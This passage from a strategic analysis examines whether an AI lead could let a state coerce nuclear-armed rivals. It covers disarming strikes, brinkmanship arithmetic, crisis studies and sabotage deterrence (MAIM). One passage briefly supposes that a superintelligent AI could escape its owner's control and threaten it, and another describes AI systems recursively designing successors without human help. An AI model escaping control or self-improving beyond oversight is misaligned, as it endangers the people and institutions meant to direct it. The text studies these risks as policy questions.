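Different leaders would require different odds of success before attacking. Pimpale suggests that an authoritarian government, or one already at war, might accept losing a city or two. To be 95 per cent confident that no more than two of 620 warheads would get through, a leader would need an attack about 99.87 per cent effective per warhead, compared with 99.992 per cent for a leader who could tolerate none. The lower requirement allows a failure rate about sixteen times as high. According to a comment under *Superintelligence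 vs. The Second Strike*, a state less concerned for its own civilians needs a smaller technological advantage before it will strike.

Pimpale expects better AI to lower the political barrier as well. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands. This might make a threat to attack the rival's weapons more believable, though the weapons would be no easier to find.

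Threatening to disarm a rival also gives it warning. Pimpale finds a disarming strike most feasible as a surprise attack in peacetime, when mobile launchers are in their garrisons and only a few submarines are at sea. Kristensen and colleagues estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that China had about 34 warheads on its missiles in January 2026. A strike with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each warhead would have a 71 per cent chance of destroying all 34, although the attacker would still have to destroy the stored warheads before anyone could load them. After an ultimatum, the rival can disperse its launchers, send submarines to sea and arm many more missiles. A state that makes such a threat must therefore be able to disarm an alerted rival, which takes a larger lead than a surprise attack would.

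Secrecy creates a similar conflict, because a rival can't yield to a capability it doesn't know about but can start to counter one that the leader reveals. Winter-Levy thinks a sudden improvement in analysing existing intelligence could stay hidden, whereas other states would see underwater sensor networks and large missile defences being built. But the improvement in analysis would be hard to use for compellence, since the leader would have to prove that it could find the rival's weapons without showing how.

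### From better models to deployed forces

A state with the best AI models may still lack the satellites, drones and interceptors that a disarming strike would need. Pimpale sets his scenario between 2032 and 2038, when he expects AI to do most programming and routine office work. He estimates that the leader would need two to five years to build these forces after gaining a sufficient AI lead. He does not say how many months ahead the leader would have to be, only that a smaller lead makes success harder.

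Pimpale's forecast depends on AI cutting the cost of military hardware about tenfold, even without better robots. As evidence, he cites the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and administration make up roughly half of spending at one and 70 per cent at the other. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, the remaining costs, which include parts, materials and assembly, would also have to fall by about 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale thinks parts could become far cheaper, citing a satellite instrument that sells for over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. Such savings are plausible for some parts, but one example does not show that they are possible for whole weapons.

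A tenfold reduction might also be too small. Pimpale illustrates the economics of missile defence with a $10 million interceptor and a $1 million missile, so the attacker can always add missiles more cheaply than the defender can stop them. In his example of how AI could reverse this, the interceptor's price falls a hundredfold, to $100,000. A tenfold reduction would bring it to $1 million, the same as the missile, even if the rival added no decoys.

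The example also assumes that the rival's costs do not fall. That may be reasonable for Russia, which has no significant AI industry, but much less so for China. Suppose the American lead over China stayed at seven months, the present figure that Pimpale uses, and the construction programme took two years. Seven months in, China would have AI as good as the United States had at the start, leaving it 17 months to use that AI to design countermeasures or make its own missiles cheaper. The leader would still have better AI throughout, and Pimpale believes it could answer each countermeasure faster than the rival could produce the next. It is less clear that the leader could also build each answer faster, because construction and testing take time even when design does not. The Trump administration estimates that its Golden Dome missile shield will take three years. *Superintelligence vs. The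 Second Strike* describes that estimate as generous and still long enough for a rival to build more warheads.

Much faster progress would give the rival less time to respond. *AI and International Security* (2026), by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI, offers an illustration, not a forecast, in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040 the technology would have made a century's worth of progress at the old rate, and the last of the 12 submarines in the next American class would not yet have made its first deployment. Defenders can be slow too, since a navy may need decades to replace its submarines, even if it can put up netting and decoys quickly. The security officials interviewed for the paper often said that how well armed forces absorb new technology matters most. A leader that absorbed it slowly could have much better models than its rival for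 years without gaining much military advantage.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives separate answers for different rivals. The United States probably could not disarm China, because China's own AI industry would help it keep repairing its deterrent. Russia has far more warheads but little ability to compete in AI, so it might hold out against a direct attack and still keep losing ground until its economy or government gave way. Smaller nuclear powers would be easier to disarm because they have fewer weapons and fewer ways to deliver them. A lead big enough to disarm North Korea could therefore be far too small to disarm China, the rival whose agreement an AI settlement would most need.

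## Does capability or resolve decide nuclear coercion?

A leader that cannot disarm its rival can still try to frighten it into giving way by taking steps that might end in a nuclear war neither side wants. Sam Winter-Levy told Rodriguez that the "balance of nerves" matters more than the balance of power in such contests. The United States has an economy about 15 times the size of Russia's and far stronger conventional forces. But it has limited leverage over Russia on anything the Russians care about enough, because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear escalation.

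If resolve decides nuclear coercion, better AI would do little to help the leading state compel a nuclear-armed rival. But resolve may depend partly on capability, since a state that expects to lose less in a war can accept a greater risk of one. How far its expected losses would have to fall depends on what it is demanding.

### A competition in risk-taking

Schelling called brinkmanship a competition in risk-taking. A government can put its forces on alert or send ships towards a blockade, and each such step slightly raises the chance of a war that nobody decided to start. A radar operator might misread a signal, or a commander who has lost contact with headquarters might open fire.

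Each step endangers both sides equally. The side that reaches its limit first gives way, even if it has the stronger army. A leader that wants to compel its rival this way has to accept some real chance of disaster, because a safe manoeuvre would put no pressure on the rival.

### How much risk will each side run?

A simple calculation gives each side's limit. Let W be a side's payoff if the other side yields, Y its payoff if it yields itself, and D its payoff if disaster comes. Suppose it believes that standing firm will end in disaster with probability r, and that otherwise the other side will yield. Standing firm is then worth (1 − r)W + rD, and the side will do so as long as this is at least as good as yielding:

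(1 − r)W + rD ≥ Y

Solving for r gives

r ≤ (W − Y)/(W − D)

The right-hand side is the critical risk, the highest chance of disaster a state will accept rather than yield. It rises with the difference in payoff between winning and yielding, and falls as disaster gets worse.

Suppose a leader demands that its rival put strict limits on its AI programme. If the leader backs down, the rival keeps what it has, so the rival's W is 0. It would lose 60 by yielding and 100 in a disaster, so its critical risk is 60/100, or 60 per cent. The leader would gain 20 if the rival yielded, lose nothing by dropping the demand, and lose 100 in a disaster, so its critical risk is 20/120, or about 17 per cent. The leader will therefore drop its demand long before the rival gives in.

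Military superiority can change this by reducing what the leader would lose in a disaster. If the leader's defences cut its loss from 100 to 50, its critical risk rises only to 29 per cent. At a loss of 20 it reaches 50 per cent, and at 10 it reaches 67 per cent. The leader's critical risk exceeds the rival's only if the leader expects to lose less than about 13, roughly an eighth of what the rival would lose.

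Reducing the loss that far would be very hard, since even a 99 per cent effective strike would leave China with about six warheads. The leader's loss also may not fall in proportion to the number of warheads that reach it. A president who would find the destruction of ten cities intolerable may not be much bolder if the rival can destroy only 100 cities instead of 200. If so, superiority adds little to the leader's resolve until it comes close to a disarming capability, and then it adds a great deal.

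Winter-Levy says that nuclear weapons generally limit how far a state can be coerced when its territory or the survival of its regime is at stake. The formula shows why. If the rival would lose 95 by yielding and 100 in a disaster, it will accept up to a 95 per cent risk of disaster. The leader would accept the same risk only if it would lose about 1 in a disaster.

The leader might instead threaten something milder than nuclear war, which it could inflict more safely. But suppose the rival would lose only 40 from the milder harm and would still lose 60 by yielding. Its critical risk is then 150 per cent, which means it would rather suffer the harm for certain than yield. The credibility of a threat matters only if the threatened harm is worse for the rival than yielding.

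This assumes that each side knows its own payoffs and can estimate the other's chance of yielding. In practice, a leader whose true limit is 17 per cent might win because the rival thinks the leader's limit is 70 per cent. Both sides therefore have reason to exaggerate their limits. An AI lead could make these misjudgements worse. Delaney argues in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that a state can estimate its adversary's data-centre capacity from satellite images but has much more trouble learning which algorithms run there and what they can do.

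### Does a smaller demand need a smaller lead?

A smaller demand lowers the rival's critical risk because the rival loses less by yielding. It may also lower the leader's, since the leader has less to win. In the table, the rival's loss from disaster is 100. The last column shows how far the leader must reduce its own loss from disaster before it will accept more risk than the rival.

| Demand | Rival's loss if it yields | Leader's gain | Rival's critical risk | Leader's critical risk if disaster costs it 100 | Leader overtakes if disaster costs it less than |
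|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full terms | 60 | 20 | 60% | 17% | 13 |
| Half as much | 30 | 10 | 30% | 9% | 23 |
| A quarter as much | 15 | 5 | 15% | 5% | 28 |
| Terms cheap for the rival | 15 | 20 | 15% | 17% | 113 |

Scaling the demand down helps only up to a point. As long as the rival loses three times what the leader gains, the leader can never win with a disaster cost above about 33, however little it asks for. The leader does better by seeking terms that it values highly and that matter little to the rival, as in the last row, where it needs no superiority.

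A ban on AI-assisted bioweapons, the narrowest agreement Amodei has discussed, might be a small loss for the rival, which has its own reasons to want one. A ceiling on the rival's most advanced systems probably would not be. But the terms a rival loses least by accepting are also the easiest to obtain through inducement. A rival that loses 15 by complying will accept any trustworthy offer worth more than 15, so the leader need not run a 15 per cent risk of nuclear war to get its agreement. Limited aims therefore make compellence easier without giving it any advantage over inducement.

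A strong leader may not keep its aims limited, either. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* models a state that demands part of something its target already owns. If the target refuses, the two fight a war for the whole prize, and each suffers a fixed loss from fighting. The coercer doesn't know how much the target would mind fighting. A larger demand gains the coercer more if the target accepts, but the target is more likely to refuse it.

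For example, suppose the prize is worth 100, the leader has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost the leader 20. The leader knows only that fighting would cost the rival between 0 and 40, with every value equally likely. The rival can expect 50 minus its costs from fighting, so it will accept any demand up to 50 plus its costs. The leader's best demand is 60, which the rival has a 25 per cent chance of refusing because it refuses if its costs are below 10.

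Now suppose the leader grows stronger, so that it has a 70 per cent chance of winning and would lose only 10 by fighting. Its best demand rises to 85, and the chance of refusal rises to 37.5 per cent. If it had kept its demand at 60, the rival would certainly have accepted. The leader's extra strength gets it better terms on average, but its threats fail more often.

Suppose instead that the original leader knows its rival is more resolute and would suffer losses of at most 30 in a war. The leader lowers its demand to 55, and the chance of refusal falls to about 17 per cent. These two effects match Sechser's main hypotheses. The first is that more powerful coercers make riskier demands. The second is that coercers succeed more often against targets they believe to be resolute, because they demand less of them.

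His leading example is the Soviet campaign against Finland in 1939. To protect Leningrad from a German attack, Stalin demanded a naval base on the Hankö peninsula, a new border and several islands. He expected to beat Finland easily, so he conceded little and passed up several chances to accept Finnish counteroffers. The war that followed killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers. Finland ceded more than Stalin had first demanded, but he had hoped to get his demands without fighting.

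Finland had no nuclear weapons, and Sechser's model ends in an ordinary war that one side wins. Against a nuclear-armed rival, an overambitious demand could do the leader much more harm. But the temptation he describes is relevant to proposals that call for the largest possible lead in AI and leave the terms for later. A leader that demanded more as its lead grew might never reach the point where the rival would rather settle.

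### What past nuclear crises show

*Nuclear Blackmail and Nuclear Balance* (Betts 1987) uses declassified documents to study how leaders made decisions in crises over Berlin, Korea, the Taiwan Straits and the Middle East. In most of the cases, the United States tried to deter Soviet or Chinese military action by hinting that it might use nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union also made nuclear threats on a few occasions. Betts suggests that American presidents were not consciously bluffing, but were also not prepared to face the consequences if their threats failed.

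That fits poorly with the critical-risk formula, which assumes that a government knows how much risk it will accept. These presidents seem to have started running risks before they had decided how much they would accept. Betts also disputes the common belief that the United States was barely vulnerable in the 1950s. If he is right, even a large advantage in weapons did not protect the United States from serious harm in a nuclear war.

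Two statistical studies published side by side in January 2013 reached opposite conclusions. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) examined 52 "nuclear crisis dyads", each pairing two nuclear-armed states in a crisis, and found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to prevail. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter of his later book, he puts the difference at more than tenfold. Kroenig thinks superiority strengthens resolve because a superior state can run greater risks. In the formula, this means superiority works by making disaster less harmful to that state.

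The tenfold difference comes from a small number of cases. If each confrontation appears in the data twice, once from each side, the 52 dyads contain only 26 confrontations. In a simple comparison of success rates, the superior side could be more than ten times as successful only if the inferior side won no more than two of them, so reclassifying one crisis could change the ratio a great deal.

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, analysed more than 200 threats that states made between 1918 and 2001 to compel others to act. States with nuclear weapons were no more likely to succeed than states without them. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that such a threat works best if the challenger could take what it wants by force, or could carry out its punishment with little harm to its own interests. Nuclear weapons are poorly suited to both, since they would wreck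 territory the challenger might want to seize, and using them would seriously harm its interests even if nobody fired back.

An AI lead might be more useful than a nuclear arsenal by the same two tests. It might let a leader seize contested territory with conventional forces, or disable a rival's power grid without killing many people. But a nuclear-armed rival could still retaliate, so the leader could punish it at little risk to itself only if it was confident that the rival wouldn't do so.

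### Why do the studies disagree?

Kroenig and his critics Sechser and Fuhrmann asked different questions. In a 2013 blog exchange, Kroenig said he wanted to know whether having a larger nuclear arsenal than its opponent helps a state achieve its goals in a high-stakes crisis. Sechser and Fuhrmann asked whether having nuclear weapons helps a state change another's behaviour. By Kroenig's standard, the state with the larger arsenal can win a crisis by standing firm and keeping what it already has, without compelling anyone. His results may therefore partly reflect successful deterrence, which is easier than compellence.

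Neither sample closely matches an AI leader facing China. Kroenig's sample has comparable opponents but includes crises in which the superior state was only defending itself. Sechser and Fuhrmann's covers comparable demands, but many of the targets could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

The results also depend on how a study defines success. In 1990 and 1991, the United States threatened Iraq to make it leave Kuwait. Iraq refused, and American forces drove it out after six weeks of fighting. Sechser counts the threat as a failure even though the United States got what it wanted, because a successful threat would have made the war unnecessary. A study that measured only whether states achieved their aims would count it as a success.

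The Cuban missile crisis can be read differently depending on which state counts as the challenger. Sechser and Fuhrmann's 2017 book treats the United States as the challenger and the Soviet Union as the target. In a review of the book in *Roundtable XI-15* (Trager, Beardsley and colleagues, 2020), Kyle Beardsley suggested that the Soviet Union could be seen as the challenger instead. Before Soviet missiles arrived in Cuba, the United States had missiles in Turkey and had given Fidel Castro no assurances. By the end of the crisis, it had agreed to withdraw those missiles and had given Castro some assurances. On that reading, the Soviet Union succeeded against a state with a much larger arsenal.

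The 2017 book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* added 19 case studies to the statistics. Its chapter *Standoffs* sets out the opposing view, that nuclear weapons give a state leverage in a crisis even if nobody mentions them. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that nuclear weapons are often redundant, that the consequences of using them would be too severe, and that the challenger usually has too little at stake to justify using them. They also doubt that brinkmanship solves these problems.

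Beardsley found the case persuasive but not conclusive. He points out that a statistical test that finds no clear effect does not prove that no effect exists. The problem is worse with few cases, and Robert Trager counts only 19 overt nuclear threats in the historical record. If each had a 30 per cent chance of working, luck alone could easily produce anywhere from two to nine successes, or 11 to 47 per cent, so a test on so few cases could miss quite a large effect.

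States also choose whether to build nuclear weapons. If the most ambitious states, or those that had struggled to get their way, were more likely to build them, those states might fail often with nuclear weapons but would have failed even more often without them. Beardsley adds that states with a stronger bargaining position probably demand more. In the worked example above, growing stronger improved the leader's terms but raised its failure rate from 25 to 37.5 per cent. A data set that recorded only successes and failures would therefore make its strength look useless or even harmful.

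Crises are not a random sample of disputes either. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) observe that states enter and leave crises according to their interests and military strength. The states still in a crisis once it is serious tend to have similar combinations of commitment and capability. A badly outmatched state may have given way before any crisis began, and a study of crises would then miss a case where superiority worked easily. It would also miss failures, such as threats the stronger state never made because it knew they would not work.

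Another reviewer, Dan Reiter, accepts that nuclear threats usually fail but doubts that they always have to. He notes that Sechser and Fuhrmann themselves find that brinkmanship seemed to influence events in two important cases. He suggests that a government might care less about international backlash when the stakes are highest. He compares nuclear coercion to a fire axe behind glass, a tool for rare and desperate circumstances. An AI leader that thought its survival was in danger might see its situation as one of those circumstances.

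Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev question what kind of nuclear advantage counts. Their *Survivability Not Superiority* revisits Kroenig's question and, as the title indicates, emphasises whether an arsenal can survive an attack. By contrast, *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* describes recent research showing that states have kept trying to cancel out their rivals' nuclear advantages and make their rivals' forces less survivable. Governments would have little reason to spend money on this if they thought second-strike forces made the balance irrelevant, so their behaviour shows that they believe superiority matters, though they could be wrong.

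Studies have found that nuclear weapons have no effect on crises, a limited effect or a substantial one. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that this disagreement is unsurprising because different crises work in different ways. The record therefore doesn't show how much superiority a leader needs, but there is reason to doubt that a modest advantage reliably compels anyone, since even Kroenig's results do not isolate attempts to make a nuclear-armed state give something up.

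### Who has more at stake over AI?

Because resolve depends on stakes, a leader's chances of coercing a rival depend partly on how the rival sees advanced AI. Delaney thinks a country that built superintelligence alone would be more likely than not to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Other states would then keep their independence only if that country allowed it. A rival that believed this would see a demand to stop its AI work as a demand to surrender its sovereignty, and would run enormous risks to resist.

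Readers who replied to Delaney were sceptical. One, who had spent some time investigating the question, put the chance of a decisive advantage below 10 per cent, because it would be so hard to reliably undermine a rival's nuclear forces. Another expected advanced AI to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, and thought its military uses would spread as gradually as those of computers did.

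The disagreement has a large effect on the margin a leader needs. Suppose the rival thinks it would lose 100 by falling behind for good if the leader gained a decisive advantage, but only 20 otherwise. If it puts the chance of a decisive advantage at 50 per cent, its expected loss from yielding is 60, as in the first example. At 10 per cent, the expected loss is 28, so its critical risk drops from 60 to 28 per cent. The leader's critical risk then exceeds the rival's if the leader would lose less than about 51 in a disaster, rather than less than about 13.

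The terms also matter. A demand that the rival stop while the leader continues exposes the rival to the outcome Delaney fears. Mutual limits would require the rival to give up much less, provided it could verify that the leader was complying.

The leader arguably has more at stake, too. If its government believes that an unrestrained race could end in catastrophe, it will see dropping the demand as a loss rather than a return to where it started. Suppose it values an unrestrained race at −50. With W still at 20 and D at −100, its critical risk rises from 17 per cent to 70/120, or 58 per cent, almost level with the rival's 60, without any gain in military strength.

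But the rival might share the fear. A settlement that reduced the danger for both would then be easier for it to accept, and the leader would hardly need to threaten it. Fear gives the leader an advantage in resolve only if the rival doesn't feel it, but a rival that isn't afraid may suspect the leader of exaggerating the danger to stay ahead. A leader that slowed its own AI development would be more convincing than one that only told others to stop.

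If the sceptical readers are right, the rival has less reason to resist, but the leader also has less reason to risk a nuclear war. Both sides would probably turn to economic pressure, and the rival could retaliate by, for example, withholding rare earths.

A growing lead can therefore strengthen the rival's resolve as well as the leader's. As the leader's defences improve, it would lose less in a disaster and can run greater risks. But the same improvements may persuade the rival that yielding would leave it permanently at the leader's mercy. Suppose a wider lead cuts the leader's loss from disaster from 100 to 20, but raises the rival's loss from yielding from 28 to 60. The leader's critical risk rises from 17 to 50 per cent and the rival's from 28 to 60, so the rival will still run the greater risk.

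## Would a rival let a decisive AI lead develop?

A rival that expects the leader's advantage to become overwhelming has good reason to act first. If the rival can delay or wreck the leader's AI projects, the leader may never gain the near-decisive superiority that compellence seems to need. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, make this objection to Aschenbrenner's plan. As they read it, he assumes that China would not launch a preventive war while the United States was building superintelligence, and that the United States could then intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government at an acceptable cost.

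### How the threat of sabotage would work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the most widely discussed version of the objection in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War's nuclear stalemate. They think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, and they want to make that position more stable.

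The rival first has to see what the leader is doing. Advanced AI needs very large data centres, which are hard to hide, and Hendrycks and colleagues think a state could spy on most AI companies through a single undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone's software. The rival would look above all for an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research and design their successors without human help. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does such research, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year.

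The rival has reason to fear the leader's project whether or not it succeeds. The leader could lose control of its AI, which would endanger every country, or keep control and perhaps gain a decisive strategic advantage.

So the rival threatens to sabotage the project, in steps of increasing severity. It could start with espionage, then move to covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, missile strikes on data centres and, finally, attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

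The leader should hold back because it expects to lose the project before it succeeds. It could try to protect its data centres by burying them, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. The rival could also sabotage the site during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues would prefer both sides to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. They would also have states build data centres far from cities and accept inspections, so that nobody mistook an ordinary commercial AI service for a bid for dominance.

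### Stopping a project that has already begun

Hendrycks and colleagues describe MAIM as deterrence, which fits a leader that has not yet begun a recursion. But AI agents already do a good deal of AI engineering, and Rendall and colleagues think this may be the start of a recursion. If they are right, the rival is attempting compellence rather than deterrence.

The rival then faces the difficulties Schelling described, such as setting a deadline and convincing the leader that complying will end the sabotage. Others would also notice if the leader gave in, although Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that the United States could save face by saying it had slowed down because of its own safety concerns.

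Another problem, according to RAND Corporation researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, is that the leader would lose about as much by stopping as by being sabotaged, since it loses the project in both cases. If the project is worth 60 and sabotage would destroy nothing else, the leader loses 60 either way. It then has reason to stop only if it is certain that the rival will attack if it continues and won't if it stops.

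If the attack would also destroy data centres worth 20, the harm rises to 80, and the leader should stop if doing so lowers the chance of an attack by at least 75 percentage points. A narrower demand makes the threat much more effective. If the leader had to give up only fully automated research, and so lost 20, a reduction of 25 points would be enough.

This supports a recommendation by Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their reply to critics. They suggest tying the threat to especially risky methods, such as a recursion, so that the leader has a reason to choose safer ones. They also point out that the rival would disable a project it saw as an imminent danger even if its threats had failed. In Schelling's terms, that would be brute force, and it would succeed only if the sabotage worked.

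### What the critics doubt

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence. It finds that the main weakness is the red line, the act that would trigger sabotage. If the line is the start of a recursion, the recursion might move too fast for the rival to respond. An earlier line is hard to draw, because a model that is better at programming will probably be better at AI research too. The leader could also approach a recursion in steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

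Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, and that a red line can deter rivals even if it is vague. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, but no rival has tested the line by taking down the American power grid. The comparison is limited because the automation of research is gradual, whereas a blackout is a single obvious event.

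A rival might also fail to notice a decisive lead developing. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that the rival use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because the rival would need the inspections to know when to carry out its threat. Delaney adds that influential people in China appear more doubtful than Americans that large language models will lead to superintelligence. Beijing could therefore watch American progress closely and still not recognize that it was producing a decisive lead.

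Critics also doubt that sabotage would do enough damage. Developers monitor training closely and can restore an earlier saved version of a model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI's Abecassis had seen, sabotage slowed both countries' AI programmes but never halted them. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja are more confident in sabotage, citing lax security at most AI labs and a chip supply chain that a powerful state could block for months or years.

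Sabotage that only delays the leader can still limit its lead. If the leader is 12 months ahead and sabotage delays it by six months while the rival loses no time, the lead falls to six months. A six-month delay would erase most of the present American lead over China. But the lead shrinks only if the rival causes more delay than it suffers. If the leader retaliates and both sides lose six months, the lead doesn't change.

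A rival that decides delay is not enough may turn to broader punishment, which MIRI considers far more dangerous. Mazarr and his colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other's AI programme so anxiously that it might attack by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would create this danger, and that agreed red lines and inspections would reduce it. They are probably right that the danger comes from the race, but their more stable version of MAIM requires governments to cooperate while each suspects the other of seeking dominance.

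Delaney tries to quantify the argument. He thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to disempower it. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would act to set American AI back by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Together, these estimates imply a 42 per cent chance of serious sabotage. That total includes about a 25 per cent chance of sabotage after which the United States backs down, and a 17 per cent chance of sabotage after which it refuses to. These are one researcher's judgements, but they suggest that a plan for unilateral superintelligence should allow for a substantial risk of attack.

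Recent writers disagree about how likely governments are to act. Rendall and colleagues expect many officials to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over activity that seems harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and think a state might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

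Mazarr expects progress to be too slow and uneven to produce such a moment, which would reduce the temptation to attack. But if he is right, the leader may never get the overwhelming advantage it would need to force a rival to settle, even if nobody interferes.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. The case for racing assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both assumptions hold, the rival will see the leader's project as a threat to its existence and may attack before the project is finished.

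They consider three ways a leader might race without a serious risk of war. The rival might not have realised what superintelligence could do, but then the leader would have no rival to race against. The leader might hide its progress, but that would be difficult because the project would need so much energy, equipment and staff. Or the rival might believe it could win the race itself, but that would require a very close contest, which would leave the leader none of the spare time that Aschenbrenner wants for safety.

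Better security doesn't guarantee a decisive lead, because a rival that can't keep up by stealing the leader's research has more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman add that winning would itself be dangerous. An AI able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten its owner if it escaped control, and the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

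The rival has the best chance to stop the leader when the leader needs time to turn better AI into military power. Even if the leader's models improved within weeks, Pimpale allows two to five years for building the satellites and interceptors needed for a disarming strike, and the rival could watch them being deployed. The outcome would then depend largely on whether the leader could use its better AI to block sabotage during those years, as Mazarr thinks a state with superintelligence could.

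Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. Their table seems to reverse the payoffs when only one state races. To match their description, the state that races should get 2 and the other 0.

With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. If racing alone were worth 9, it would have to think the chance was at least 50 per cent. If racing alone were worth more than 10, it should race whatever it expected the other to do. A government confident that it could win safely might therefore not see a trust dilemma.

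### Would a modest lead and an offer provoke less?

A rival deciding whether to attack has to weigh the harm an attack could prevent against the likely retaliation. Suppose the rival would lose 100 if the leader gained a decisive advantage, thinks an attack has a 50 per cent chance of preventing that, and expects to lose 20 from retaliation. It should then attack if it believes the leader's chance of gaining a decisive advantage without an attack is above 40 per cent.

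A modest lead may never raise its estimate that high. Delaney notes that China would have no need to attack if it expected its AI to stay nearly as good as America's. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, but warn that American talk of a race could push China into one.

An offer can make an attack even less attractive. Suppose the leader promises terms that would reduce the rival's loss from 100 to 20, and the rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the leader will keep its word. The expected loss falls to 60, so the rival should attack only if it thinks a decisive advantage is more than 67 per cent likely.

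Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives some formal support for sharing. In his model, two states race to deploy advanced AI, and an accident would ruin both. A state that waits would suffer equally from the other's accident, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect its choice between going first and going second. This result counts against Drexler's idea of relying on warnings.

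In an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, states can cooperate when the harm from a catastrophe would exceed the gain from going first. Tan attributes the difference between their result and his to timing, since the states in their model choose before a race begins and those in his are already racing. His comparison also leaves out an agreement under which neither state deploys.

Sharing the prize does change the result. Let V be the total value of the AI, I the cost of deploying it, π the chance that it is safe, and S the share of the benefits that goes to the state that comes second. The first state can expect (1 − S)πV − I and the second SπV, apart from the catastrophe, which affects both equally. Going first is better only when

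V > I/((1 − 2S)π)

If I is 10 and π is 0.8, a state has reason to go first once the AI is worth more than 12.5, assuming the winner keeps everything. The threshold doubles to 25 if the other state gets a quarter of the benefits, and rises to 62.5 if it gets 40 per cent. With an equal split, neither state gains by going first. Tan models when states deploy AI, not whether they attack, but a rival that expected a large share of the benefits would also have less to gain from sabotage.

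The rival has to believe that it will get its share. Delaney doubts that the United States could make a promise that would still bind it after it gained a decisive advantage, and Hendrycks and Khoja say that American assurances of peaceful use would not reassure Russia. A leader with a modest lead can make more believable promises, because it would still need the rival's cooperation later and so have a reason to keep its word.

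The rival could still see the offer as a way to keep it quiet while the leader pulled ahead. It would have grounds for suspicion if the leader kept extending its lead during the talks, demanded limits it did not accept itself, or postponed all the benefits until it had won. Public statements can also raise suspicion. Katzke and Futerman think Amodei's call for "robust military superiority" gives China and Russia clear reason to worry, and Rendall and colleagues cite the Trump administration's stated aim of "global AI dominance".

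The leader could show good faith by sharing research on AI safety. Rendall and colleagues compare this to the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which help prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No state benefits if its rival loses control of an AI, so the leader can share such research without giving up much of its advantage. For the same reason, sharing it would not reassure a rival that mainly feared an AI under the leader's perfect control.

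Protecting the leader's AI industry is harder to combine with an offer. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for the United States to commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state attacks its AI infrastructure. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want a more resilient AI industry, and Mazarr favors dispersing and hardening its facilities.

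In the example without an offer, defences that halved an attack's chance of success would raise the rival's threshold for attacking from 40 to 80 per cent. But if the rival took the defences as proof that the leader wanted dominance, its estimate of that danger might rise from 30 to 85 per cent, and it would attack after all. Hendrycks and Khoja would see the defences as proof of this if the leader also refused inspections and negotiations. Mazarr would combine the defences with transparency and a formal promise not to attack the other side's AI programme.

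A lead that looks modest to China may look decisive to Russia, which is unlikely to catch up on its own. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state in that position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of stealing the best models or disrupting the projects that produced them. A settlement between the United States and China that gave Russia nothing would not remove that danger.

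## Why did the atomic monopoly not bring international control?

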